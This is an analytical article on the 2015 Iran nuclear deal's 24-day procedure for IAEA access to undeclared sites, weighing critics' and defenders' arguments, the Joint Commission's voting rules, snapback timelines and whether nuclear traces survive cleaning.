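# The 24-day inspection deadline in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal: could a suspect site be cleaned in time?

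## Nuclear inspections and the Iran deal of 2015

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually called the Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran reached in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and closer inspection of it, and in return the other parties agreed to lift the economic sanctions they had imposed over the programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, was responsible for the inspections. One of the most disputed parts of the deal was a procedure, usually counted as 24 days, for getting IAEA inspectors into a suspect site that Iran had not reported as nuclear and did not want to open. Critics said 24 days was long enough for Iran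 to clean out the site.

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran declared it terminated on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany say they had restored UN sanctions three weeks earlier, but Russia, China and Iran dispute this (Opinio Juris, *UN Sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Iran has not let inspectors back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

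### What the two sides traded

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, such as uranium-235. This isotope makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain such a reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, and Iran does it by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the uranium-238. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to a few per cent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched above 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a plant built to make reactor fuel also provides much of what is needed to make a bomb.

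Uranium enriched to 3.67% or 20% is closer to weapons grade than those percentages suggest. Natural uranium has about 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 3.67%, the ceiling Iran accepted in the deal, 26 are left, and at 20% only four. Most of the unwanted atoms are removed long before the uranium reaches weapons grade, which is why Iran's earlier production of 20% uranium had worried the other governments so much, as the Arms Control Association's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the deal explains.

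The White House published the main figures in April 2015 in *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed and would keep 6,104, of which 5,060 would enrich uranium for the next ten years. It had about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium and would keep 300 kg. American officials estimated that Iran's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon, was two to three months before the deal and would be at least a year under it. Iran also agreed to redesign its unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium, the other usual bomb material.

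Under the deal, Iran got relief from sanctions on its oil sales, banking, shipping and much else. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed the deal, ended the Council's earlier sanctions once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps. It also included a procedure for restoring them, known as snapback. A party that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could notify the Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote.

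All the arithmetic of breakout assumes that Iran enriches in plants the inspectors know about. A secret plant would sit outside it.

### How the IAEA inspects

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires member states without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Iran's entered into force in 1974. Under it, Iran must report the quantity and location of all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the report by measuring the material, comparing it with the records, sealing equipment and installing cameras. Places reported in this way are called declared sites. According to Rauf's *Resolving concerns about Iran's nuclear programme*, Iran had 18 declared nuclear facilities in 2015, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, plus nine smaller locations, all in hospitals.

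A safeguards agreement is much weaker at undeclared sites, meaning anywhere else that nuclear work might be going on. If the IAEA's director general thinks Iran's report is incomplete, the IAEA can seek a "special inspection" of such a site. It has to consult Iran first, and the agreement sets no deadline for settling a disagreement. The director general's main recourse is to report the matter to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which is made up of member states.

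The Additional Protocol is an optional second agreement, based on a model text the IAEA approved in 1997, that widens the agency's powers. A state that adopts one must also report on its uranium mines, the workshops that make its centrifuge parts, and fuel-related research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see places beyond the usual facilities, normally on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for another building on a site they are already inspecting. Iran had applied a protocol voluntarily from 2003 until early 2006, and in the JCPOA it agreed to do so again.

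When the IAEA has doubts about an undeclared site, it normally asks the state for an explanation first, but it can skip that step if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state can insist on "managed access", conditions that protect military or commercial secrets. For instance, local staff might wipe the surfaces themselves with the IAEA's swabs while the inspectors watch.

A state that is "unable" to give access must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means, but the protocol sets no deadline for resolving the dispute, according to *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter on the deal's verification rules. The protocol's 24 hours is the notice that a cooperative state receives, and it doesn't limit how long an uncooperative state can refuse access. The JCPOA's 24 days is a limit on refusal, so it is not an extension of the protocol's 24 hours.

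### Why secret programmes stay away from declared sites

A government that wanted a bomb could in principle divert material from a plant that inspectors already visit, but Hibbs and Persbo (2015) observe in *Verification in Iran* that states seeking weapons have largely avoided using safeguarded facilities for forbidden work. Iran's declared plants were also smaller than those for which the IAEA designed its methods, and Hibbs and Persbo reckon that diverting enough material for a bomb there without being noticed would take many years, if not decades.

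Iraq is the standard example of a country that pursued nuclear weapons covertly while under inspection. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that it had been running an extensive covert weapons programme alongside the research that the IAEA was inspecting, with some of the secret work close to the open work (Office of Technology Assessment, *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1995). The Additional Protocol was largely a response to Iraq. FDD (2022), a Washington think tank that opposed the Iran deal, says that North Korea, Libya and Taiwan also pursued weapons covertly while a safeguards agreement was in force.

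Evidence of undeclared Iranian nuclear facilities became public in 2002. In *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*, Acton (2015), a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted four facilities in which Iran had enriched uranium, three of which it had failed to declare as IAEA rules required. He thought "sneak-out", the use of secret facilities, was a more likely way for Iran to get a weapon than breakout. On the day the framework for the deal came out, a senior Obama administration official also told reporters that a covert path was "widely seen as the most likely way" for Iran to pursue a weapon, according to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Iran Framework Agreement* (2015).

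Building a bomb in secret would also be hard. With its declared uranium under watch, Iran would need a second, hidden supply chain: a source of natural uranium, a plant to convert it to gas, an enrichment plant, and workshops to turn the enriched uranium into metal and bomb parts. Inspectors would not find such sites by driving around a country as large as Iran. Western intelligence agencies spotted both Natanz and Fordow before Iran installed centrifuges there. The IAEA would therefore be most likely to use any access rule just after a tip from an intelligence agency, when it has an address and some reason for suspicion but no proof.

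### "Anytime, anywhere"

American politicians were already asking for much stronger inspection rights than those in the Additional Protocol before there was a deal. At a congressional hearing in January 2015, Senator Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, said that an agreement must allow inspections "anywhere, anytime, unannounced", in a recording that Wyoming Public Media (2015) rebroadcast that August. The Israeli government included the same demand in its own list that spring. By July a pressure group, the Emergency Committee for Israel, was running advertisements that urged voters to phone Schumer and hold him to that demand.

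The framework agreed in Lausanne on 2 April 2015 only partly met the demand for "anywhere, anytime" inspections. The White House fact sheet said Iran would have to let the IAEA investigate "suspicious sites" or reports of a covert enrichment, conversion, centrifuge or yellowcake plant "anywhere in the country", but it did not promise access at any time. (Yellowcake is the concentrate that mills make from uranium ore.) The plants it named are all used in producing enriched uranium. It did not name weapons design laboratories, though "suspicious sites" is broad enough to include them. The fact sheet was an American summary; the joint statement that Iran and the EU read out was far more general, and Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, complained about spin the same day.

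A reporter on that day's press call asked how fast inspectors could reach a site, to keep Iran from covering things up before they arrived. An official answered that the negotiators were still working on "a mechanism" for cases in which Iran and the IAEA disagreed about access.

Over the next three weeks, members of the administration described the deal in the terms its critics were using. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser, told CNN on 6 April that there would be "anywhere, anytime, 24/7 access" to Iran's nuclear facilities. The same day, an Israeli channel asked him whether the IAEA could go anywhere at any time, and he replied, "Yes, if we see something we want to inspect." Two weeks later Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist who had taken part in the talks, said, "We expect to have anywhere, anytime access" (Snyder and Lakshmanan, *U.S. Energy Secretary*, 2015).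 The day before Moniz's statement, an Iranian general had announced that military sites were off limits.

Jacobson (2015), in *Marco Rubio says Iran deal breaks 'anytime, anywhere' inspection promise*, reviewed the record for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that most White House statements had avoided the phrase "anytime, anywhere." That seems fair, but much of the confusion comes from Rhodes's own answers, which dealt with two kinds of site. The deal came close to round-the-clock access to declared facilities, with daily access to Natanz and continuous monitoring of stored centrifuges. For an undeclared military building, Rhodes went on to describe a request through the IAEA rather than immediate access. A television viewer could easily have heard a single promise covering both kinds of site.

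By July the administration had dropped the phrase "anytime, anywhere". Secretary of State John Kerry said that such inspections had never been on the table and that no country accepts such a rule. Hibbs and Persbo broadly agree. The nearest precedent was Iraq after the Gulf War, where inspectors worked almost without hindrance because Iraq had just been defeated. Iran had not been defeated, and it was negotiating on the premise that it kept its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access to its military sites was also a sensitive issue at home. Iran's Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, approved the deal that October on condition that inspectors could enter such sites only with the consent of the Supreme National Security Council.

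Daryl Kimball, then head of the Arms Control Association, which supported the deal, gave Jacobson a more practical reason for not asking for unlimited visits. He said they would waste inspectors' time, since inspections are only useful where there are grounds for suspicion. I think most inspectors would agree, but this does not answer the reporter's question about speed.

Acton also argues that inspectors could not physically inspect every building where Iran might hide something, so even an unlimited right of entry would not let them find a secret plant without prior evidence of where to look.

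Kerry said the American aim was to end the "interminable delays" of earlier years, and the negotiators settled on a timetable. The procedure allows 24 days from the IAEA's formal request for access. A commission of the deal's parties can decide the dispute by vote, and if Iran doesn't comply, UN sanctions can be reimposed through snapback. The provision was to last 15 years. It was slower than Schumer had asked for, but it set a deadline for ending a refusal, which neither the safeguards agreement nor the Additional Protocol does.

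### The critics' argument in four premises

The objection that Iran could use the 24 days to clean a site is a chain of four claims:

1. Iran learns which site the IAEA suspects.
2. Iran can then keep inspectors out for weeks.
3. In that time it can remove the evidence.
4. If inspectors find no evidence at the site, there is no finding against Iran, and so no penalty.

The conclusion follows only if all four conditions hold for the same site and the same kind of work. Each can be tested separately, using different kinds of evidence. There is little dispute that Iran would learn the location, because the IAEA has to identify the site and explain its concern before it can request access. How long Iran could then keep inspectors out depends on the wording of the deal and on what the other governments would do if Iran ignored the deadline.

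Whether Iran could clean a site in 24 days is a question of chemistry, and past inspections of sites that states tried to clean help answer it. The answer may differ between a hall full of centrifuges that have run on uranium gas and a room where engineers tested conventional explosives. Evidence against Iran could also come from intelligence agencies, which would probably be watching a suspect site from the moment the IAEA asked about it. A government that saw trucks and bulldozers arrive could draw its own conclusion, whether or not it could persuade anyone else.

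## How long Iran could delay an inspection

The 24 days cover only the later part of the deal's procedure for getting into an undeclared site. Paragraphs 74 to 78 of Annex I (Section Q, "Access") set out the rules. The UN Security Council attached the full text to its resolution of July 2015, so readers can easily check the rival counts of days.

### From a concern to an inspection

Under paragraph 74, the IAEA must act in good faith, keep its access requests to the minimum necessary, and not aim them at interfering with Iran's military or other national security activities. This rules out using an inspection to spy on the army, but it does not exempt a base where the IAEA suspects nuclear work. Alterman's *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites*, a legal analysis published by an Israeli research institute, goes further than the wording when it describes the process as excluding any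 site Iran calls military.

Only the IAEA can start the procedure, so a government that suspects a site has to persuade the agency to act. The IAEA first tells Iran the basis of its concern about a location and asks for clarification (paragraph 75). Iran has no deadline for answering. If its explanations do not resolve the concern, the IAEA may request access, giving its reasons in writing and making "relevant information" available (paragraph 76). The 24 days run from this request for access. Iran would need to know the location to explain the activity there, so it learns the location before the 24 days begin.

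Fradkin and Libby, in *Iran Inspections in 24 Days?*, a 2015 opinion article for the *Wall Street Journal*, expected Iran to drag out the clarification stage. Iran could ask what had prompted the concern, say it needed time to get experts to a remote site, or answer in instalments. They thought it might also claim a say in whether its own explanations were good enough. Such a claim would be weak, because the test in paragraph 76 is whether the explanations resolve "the IAEA's concerns", and the IAEA is the natural judge of those. The paragraph also doesn't require the agency to wait until Iran says it has finished explaining. Alterman points to a general promise in the deal to act in good faith, which ten years of silence would plainly break, but he concedes that Iran could delay for a while with some excuse without breaking it. *Inspections and Monitoring* concludes that the whole procedure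 would always take more than 24 days.

The IAEA chooses when to ask its first question. According to the same chapter, the agency and the governments advising it can be expected to wait until a plant under construction is too far along to hide but not yet running. This is reasonable for an enrichment plant that an intelligence agency has been watching for a year, but it helps much less with a small laboratory that is already operating when someone hears of it.

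After the IAEA requests access, Iran may propose other ways of settling the matter, and the agency must give them "due and prompt consideration" (paragraph 77). If the two sides cannot reach an arrangement within 14 days, the dispute goes to the Joint Commission, the eight-member body that oversees the deal. It also goes there if the IAEA accepts an alternative, tries it, and still cannot verify that nothing forbidden is happening. On the natural reading of paragraph 78, the 14-day limit does not cover that second case, so a failed alternative could delay the referral well past day 14. The critics leave this delay out of their counts, but the IAEA can avoid it by rejecting the alternative.

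The commission then has seven days, during which Iran is supposed to agree on a solution with the IAEA in consultation with the commission's members. If it does not, the members can vote on one in that time. Iran then has three more days to carry out the solution.

### Five votes out of eight

Each member of the Joint Commission has one vote. Most decisions need consensus, which gives Iran a veto, but five votes are enough to decide an access dispute. In such disputes, the commission's rules, in *Annex IV* (EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service), call for a meeting within three calendar days of a request. The rules set no quorum, so Iran could not block a decision by staying away.

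In 2015 the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had exactly the five votes in favour that the rule requires. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, concluded on the day of the agreement that Iran, China and Russia could not block an inspection without the support of a Western member. According to Alterman, Western governments wanted this from the rule. But an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so if one European government hesitated, the others would need Russia's or China's vote. Some critics expected such hesitation from European governments whose companies had gone back into Iran.

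President Trump announced the US withdrawal on 8 May 2018 (Congressional Research Service, *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*), and the commission met in Vienna without the Americans on 25 May (Iran Watch, *China to Continue Committing to Safeguarding and Implementing the JCPOA*, 2018). Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, said in 2020 that the United States had not taken part in any of the deal's structures since withdrawing, according to Crisis Group. Only four Western votes were left, but the rule still required five because Annex IV sets the threshold as a fixed number, not a proportion of members. From May 2018, Iran, Russia and China could therefore together block an inspection, which the five-vote rule had been meant to prevent.

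The remaining parties do not appear to have changed the rule. Lowering the threshold to four votes would have restored the 2015 voting balance, but the commission can change its procedures only by consensus, so Iran could have vetoed the change.

A vote at the IAEA gives a rough indication of whether Russia or China would have supplied the fifth vote. In June 2020 Britain, France and Germany put a resolution to the agency's Board of Governors about Iran's refusal to let inspectors into two sites, and only Russia and China voted against it, according to Responsible Statecraft (2020). The commission is a different body, and either government might have acted differently if the evidence about a site had been stronger. Still, the board vote suggests that the 24-day limit was much weaker after 2018 than the one people argued about in 2015.

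### What "would advise" commits Iran to

Under paragraph 78, when Iran and the IAEA cannot agree, the commission's members "would advise on the necessary means" to resolve the concern. Fradkin and Libby argue that a right to advise is not a right to determine, so Iran could ignore the advice. They add that the "necessary means" are defined earlier in the paragraph as those "agreed between Iran and the IAEA". On that reading, Iran's last three days do not begin until Iran has agreed to the means.

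This second argument goes too far, because the members vote only when there is no agreement, and the vote would have no purpose if Iran had to carry out only what it had agreed to. Annex IV repeats the word "advise" in its list of the commission's functions, but its voting rule provides that access matters "are to be decided" by consensus or five votes. The better reading is that Iran has to do what five members decide. Even so, the negotiators did not write "determine", and a government looking for an excuse would use that.

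The wording would matter less for sanctions than it seems to, because no court rules on whether Iran has broken the deal. A government that wants to restore UN sanctions decides for itself whether a refusal amounts to "significant non-performance". The wording would still matter when that government tried to convince others, since Russia or China could say that Iran had only declined advice.

Five votes do not guarantee entry, either. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* points out that the commission could ask for something less than access, such as documents or a visit to a neighbouring building.

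### The competing counts on one calendar

Suppose the IAEA has already asked for clarification, is not satisfied, and requests access in writing on 1 March. Iran refuses at every stage, even after five members of the commission vote for an inspection. One of those five lodges a formal complaint on the day the 24 days run out.

A complaint about any alleged breach of the deal goes through a separate procedure in paragraph 36 of the main text. The commission has 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers may then take another 15 days, during which a three-person advisory board can also give a non-binding opinion. The commission then has up to five days to consider that opinion. After that, the complaining government can notify the Security Council, which starts the 30-day snapback period.

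| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Before 1 March | IAEA raises its concern and asks Iran to explain (no time limit) |
| 0 | 1 March | Written request for access |
| 14 | 15 March | Last day for Iran and the IAEA to reach an arrangement |
| 21 | 22 March | Last day for the Joint Commission to act |
| 24 | 25 March | Last day for Iran to comply; complaint lodged |
| 39 | 9 April | Commission's 15 days on the complaint end |
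| 54 | 24 April | Ministers' and advisory board's 15 days end |
| 59 | 29 April | Commission's final five days end; notice to the Security Council |
| 89 | 29 May | Security Council's 30 days end; UN sanctions return at midnight |

Twenty-four days is the correct limit on how long Iran can refuse access and still claim to be following the procedure. Acton used the figure this way, writing that on day 25 Iran would be in non-compliance and the other parties could bring back sanctions. Chin and Lincy do too, but they put the request for clarification at "day 0", as if that step took no time.

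The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counts 54 days by adding 30 days of dispute settlement to the 24. The centre is right that Iran would suffer no immediate penalty on day 25. But its figure leaves out the commission's final five days and includes Iran's written clarifications in the first two weeks, which under paragraph 78 start only with the later request for access. The centre also says the Security Council "could decide" to restore sanctions, but under the resolution they would return unless the Council decided to stop them.

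Fradkin and Libby put the time before a government could go to the Security Council at "63 or even 78 days." They do not show their addition, but the numbers fit 14 + 7 + 7 + 30 + 5 and 14 + 7 + 7 + 45 + 5. They seem to count one week for Iran to consult the commission and another for the commission to advise, but paragraph 78 allows seven days in total for "the process of consultation with, and any action by," the members. They also seem to leave out Iran's three days to comply. Correcting both errors would reduce the 63 days to 14 + 7 + 3 + 30 + 5, or 59, only four days fewer and the same as day 59 in the table.

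The bigger problem with Fradkin and Libby's higher figure is that they count 15 days for the foreign ministers and then another 15 for the advisory board. Under paragraph 36, the board works "in parallel with (or in lieu of)" the ministers, and the whole thing is a "30-day process". They are right that the deal sets no deadline for appointing the board's members and no method for choosing the independent one. Iran can ask for a board itself and could then be slow to name its member. A complaining government would presumably answer that the 30 days had passed anyway.

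Their main estimate is that three months or more could pass after the IAEA first reveals its interest in a site. This depends mostly on how long the clarification stage lasts. To get from 59 days to three months, Iran would have to prolong that stage for about a month, which is not far-fetched.

William Tobey, a former American official who had worked on nuclear non-proliferation, calculated that sanctions would return after 85 days. His figure fits 24 + 30 + 30, with sanctions back the next day, and would be 90 with the five days he left out. According to the website The Tower, which summarized his article, Tobey thought that Iran might defy the commission and then relent at about day 70. The other parties would then have to choose between accepting a late visit and wrecking the deal. Day 70 in the table is 10 May, when the complaint would already be before the Security Council. The other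 parties could still accept the visit under Resolution 2231, which keeps sanctions lifted if the government that gave notice tells the Council within the 30 days that the issue is resolved.

Tobey's scenario fits a natural reading of the text. Iran could keep inspectors out from March until late May and escape UN sanctions, as long as the complaining government accepted the late visit. But Iran would have to openly defy a commission decision for the last two months, and other governments could draw conclusions from that without waiting for the inspectors. So long a delay would be much harder to pass off as ordinary paperwork than a 24-day one.

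All these counts apply only if a government waits for the inspection procedure to finish before it lodges a complaint. Alterman finds nothing in the deal that requires it to wait. A government that believed Iran was cheating could complain at once. If it did so on 1 March, it could notify the Security Council on 5 April, and sanctions could return at the end of 5 May. He accepts that the good-faith clauses might require the government to seek an inspection first, but he thinks obstruction by Iran would outweigh that.

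The procedure can also take much longer, because the parties can extend the 15-day periods by consensus. Britain, France and Germany formally complained of Iranian violations on 14 January 2020. The discussions were due to end within 15 days, but the parties extended them on 23 January and then indefinitely on 4 February (Iran Watch, *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*). The Security Council stage, by contrast, ran on schedule when the three governments used it in 2025. About a month after their notice, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal for six months failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, and sanctions were to return the following evening (Global Issues, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*, 2025).

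Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) reported a week earlier that Russia had objected to the three skipping the dispute procedure. The resolution only "encourages" the parties to settle disputes through that procedure, but the deal itself expects the complaining government to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust it. So a government that skipped the earlier stages to save time would give Russia and China a legal objection.

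### The Additional Protocol as the alternative

Tobey also complained that 24 days undercut the Additional Protocol's 24 hours. But he confused two powers. The 24 hours are the notice the protocol requires for a visit, while special inspections come from the older safeguards agreement. The IAEA would need a special inspection if Iran refused a visit. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, explain that the director general can respond to a refusal by calling for a special inspection, which might need the Board of Governors' approval. Neither power comes with a deadline.

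The protocol is faster, though, where the state cooperates. The Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria* (1998), which covers Austria and twelve other EU states and follows the IAEA's model, has the same preliminary stage as the Iran deal. But the IAEA can skip that stage if delay "would prejudice the purpose" of the visit, so if it feared a clean-up, it could go straight to requesting access with 24 hours' notice. Paragraph 75 of the Iran deal has no such exception.

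Tobey expected Iran to argue that the deal's longer process had replaced the one in the Additional Protocol. Paragraph 74 is a good answer to that argument, since it makes the deal's procedure "without prejudice" to the safeguards agreement and the protocol. The IAEA could ask for access under the protocol first and turn to Section Q if Iran refused, losing little time.

The Additional Protocol is narrower than Section Q. When the agency picks a location outside the declared ones, the visit is for taking environmental samples, and the state may offer a neighbouring location if it is "unable" to open the one requested. Section Q also covers "activities inconsistent with the JCPOA", a phrase broad enough to include some weapons work that involves no nuclear material.

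In the 2020 dispute, Iran refused inspections under the older rules. The two sites dated from well before the deal, and Iran maintained that the IAEA had no legal basis for inspecting them. After the board passed its resolution, Iran's envoy replied that it "cannot create any legal obligation" to let the inspectors in (PBS's *Germany, France, U.K. press Iran to provide atomic site access*). No rule set a date on which that refusal would become a breach with consequences. Even the longest delays that critics calculated under the deal were an improvement on this, at least while the five votes were available.

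### Showing Iran the evidence

Critics also complained about secrecy, a separate issue from how many days Iran could delay. The IAEA has to tell Iran why it suspects a site, and the evidence will often come from a foreign intelligence service. The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that such services would withhold tips if they thought the IAEA would have to pass them to Tehran. Fradkin and Libby warned that if the IAEA protected its sources, Iran could say it had never received a proper request.

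The 1998 protocol already obliges the IAEA to give its reasons for a visit in writing. Under the Iran deal, the agency must also supply the "basis" for its concerns and "relevant information", though not everything it knows. The IAEA could presumably describe what it suspects without revealing where the information came from. Iran could more easily contest a vague request, though, so protecting a source could delay the inspection somewhat.

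*Inspections and Monitoring*, which is fairly favourable to the deal, accepts that governments might keep intelligence to themselves to protect a source, because they doubt that an inspection would expose anything, or because they would rather keep watching a site or sabotage it. A government with a well-placed spy would face that choice under any rule that required telling Iran in advance where inspectors would go. The objection is sound, but only a right to enter sites unannounced would really address it.

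The Bipartisan Policy Center also objected that the procedure puts the burden of proof on the IAEA, which needs access to find evidence, but this objection is less convincing. To request access, the agency needs a "concern" and a basis for it, not proof. Under paragraph 78, the test is then whether the IAEA can verify the *absence* of forbidden activity. If Iran offers nothing that settles the question, the dispute goes to the commission even though nobody has shown that Iran did anything wrong.

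### A penalty too heavy to use

If Iran ignored the commission, the main penalty would be the return of all UN sanctions, which Iran had said it would treat as grounds to stop carrying out its side of the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that inspectors would avoid confrontations over weak leads: "No one would want to cause a diplomatic fracas over a shed."

In theory, a government could impose a smaller penalty. After the dispute procedure, it could stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", which let it restore some of its own sanctions without going to the Security Council. However, Iran had said that it could also stop performing its commitments if sanctions returned only in part. If UN sanctions returned, contracts that companies had already signed with Iran would be exempt as long as they were consistent with the deal. This would reduce the harm to Iran without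 making it any easier for a government to decide to restore the sanctions.

Alterman thought the governments might not want to pursue an inspection that could end the deal, and the complaint that the Europeans left open in 2020 is consistent with that. Governments are also harder to persuade when the evidence is weak. Five governments might have acted within 24 days on a photograph of a centrifuge hall, but an uncorroborated tip about one building on an army base might never have led to a request for access.

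## What critics and defenders claimed in 2015

The argument over the 24 days took place while Congress was deciding whether to block the deal. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, passed in May 2015, gave Congress 60 days to study the text and a chance to vote against it. Republicans controlled both chambers, and most of them opposed the deal. Radio Zamaneh's *Prominent scientists sign letter praising nuclear pact* reported that President Obama said he would veto a resolution against it. To sustain the veto, he needed the support of at least a third of either chamber, according to The Times of Israel's *Top US scientists pen letter in support of Iran deal* (2015), which in practice meant keeping enough Democrats on his side.

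On 15 July, the day after the deal, a reporter asked Obama about Israeli Prime Minister Netanyahu's objection that Iran could delay access to military facilities for 24 days. The White House transcript, *Press Conference by the President* (2015), records several arguments in his reply. He said inspectors would count the uranium that came out of Iran's mines, and Iran would have to explain any that went missing. The United States and its partners could overrule an Iranian objection without Russia or China. He argued that a nuclear plant was not something Iran could "put on a dolly and kind of wheel off somewhere". American intelligence would watch the site during any delay, and the government could show other countries what it saw. He also said that any nuclear material at the site "leaves a trace", which he called high school physics.

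For the rest of the summer, officials and scientists repeated three of these points in various combinations: that traces survive cleaning, that inspectors would catch a secret programme through its supplies, and that a deadline is better than no deadline. Each addresses a different part of the critics' argument.

### Traces that survive cleaning

Energy Secretary Moniz, more than other defenders, argued that Iran could not remove all the evidence in 24 days because traces would remain. He told senators on 23 July that environmental sampling could detect microscopic traces of nuclear material even after someone had tried to remove it (Moniz 2015, *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee*). His example was the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where inspectors asked for access in February 2003, waited six months and still found signs of nuclear activity.

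An Energy Department official told The New York Times that testing centrifuges, converting uranium and producing uranium metal all spread contamination (*Provision in Iran Accord Is Challenged by Some Nuclear Experts*, 2015). The official compared cleaning it up to trying to get all the grease off a car that had done 100,000 miles.

Moniz expressed confidence only about detecting nuclear material. In an NPR interview carried by the radio station WFDD, Robert Siegel asked him whether a country could dismantle and hide "something consequential" in 24 days. Moniz replied that the use of nuclear material would be "quite detectable". He added that Iran had also promised not to engage in other work needed for a nuclear explosive. That promise doesn't answer Siegel's question, because it gives inspectors no way to detect a violation.

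The Energy Department official went a little further and conceded that Iran might at first be able to hide work on the high-explosive triggers for a bomb. The official thought this would become hard once the Iranians used uranium in the tests, because it would then be "spread all over the place". That seems right about tests with uranium, but the critics' concern still applies to earlier work.

On 8 August, 29 American scientists wrote to Obama in support of the deal. They included Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, and several Nobel laureates. The text, in The Iran Primer's *US Scientists Endorse Deal in Obama Letter*, describes the 24-day cap as "unprecedented" and says that it will allow effective inspection for the "activities of greatest concern". The scientists named these activities: secret enrichment, building plants for reprocessing or reconversion, and implosion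 tests using uranium. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. In an implosion test, engineers set off explosives around a metal core to see whether they squeeze it evenly.)

The list in the scientists' letter is narrower than it first appears. Enrichment and uranium implosion tests both involve nuclear material. A reprocessing plant under construction contains none, so there the scientists were presumably relying on the difficulty of hiding a large, heavily shielded building. They did not say that 24 days was short enough to catch explosive tests without uranium or design work on a computer.

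### Catching a secret programme through its supplies

The supply-chain argument mainly concerns the critics' last premise, that a clean site means no finding against Iran. If uranium went missing from a monitored mine or mill, the accounts would still show the shortfall, no matter how well Iran had cleaned the building where the uranium ended up. Obama also used the argument to suggest that there would probably be no secret plant to inspect.

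At the 28 July hearing recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015), Secretary of State Kerry said the IAEA would follow Iran's uranium from production onward for 25 years and would continuously monitor centrifuge manufacturing, so that neither uranium nor centrifuges could be diverted to a covert plant. In *Science-Based Nuclear Security and the Iran Agreement*, a speech from the end of August, Moniz (2015) called this surveillance one of the deal's two unique measures, along with the fixed time limit for access. He thought the two together would make detection likely enough to deter Iran from cheating.

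The Bipartisan Policy Center accepted that Iran would find it extremely difficult to supply a secret plant from its declared ones, but objected that Iran could build a second programme entirely from other sources. Iran had long bought centrifuge equipment on the black market, and UN experts had reported the month before that it was still looking for key items abroad. The deal also allowed Iran to exchange its enriched uranium for natural uranium on the world market, and the centre thought it might smuggle in more. Olli Heinonen, formerly the IAEA's deputy director general in charge of safeguards, reminded a House task force on 22 July that past proliferators had used undeclared material as well as undeclared sites (Heinonen 2015, *Testimony on 'The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing'*).

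Smuggling is plausible, if not easy, because the quantities are small. Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, a common benchmark for one bomb, takes roughly five to seven tonnes of natural uranium, depending on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. As yellowcake, that would fit in a single shipping container. Iran would still have to find a seller and hide the rest of the supply chain.

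Centrifuges were a weaker point. Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, told senators on 4 August that inspectors could count and number the rotor tubes (the spinning part of a centrifuge) that Iran declared, but that the deal gave them no way to check whether the declaration was complete. David Albright, a former weapons inspector in Iraq, headed the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group. He said some experts had speculated that Iran had made as many as 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, a more powerful model than the ones it was using to enrich uranium under the deal. His own estimates assumed about 1,200. Heinonen raised the same difficulty about materials, because nobody outside Iran knew how much special steel and carbon fibre it had already stockpiled. Albright proposed pressing Iran for its import records and checking them with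 the suppliers.

Tracking uranium and centrifuges would not reveal a laboratory that uses neither. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought this made weapons research the most likely use of a secret site. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, and after 15 years the deal would let it do so on an industrial scale. It seemed to have much more to learn about building a bomb, and a weapons laboratory would be easier to hide than an enrichment plant. This is a reasonable account of Iran's incentives, although a finished weapon design has no military use without fissile material.

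### A deadline where there had been none

Defenders also argued that 24 days was an improvement on the older rules, which could be true even if Iran could keep inspectors out for weeks. Moniz told the senators that the deal left the Additional Protocol's 24-hour notice in place and added a way of settling disputes if Iran refused. The following week he told the House committee that there had never been a cutoff before. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association called the process "an extra layer of assurance" in The New York Times.

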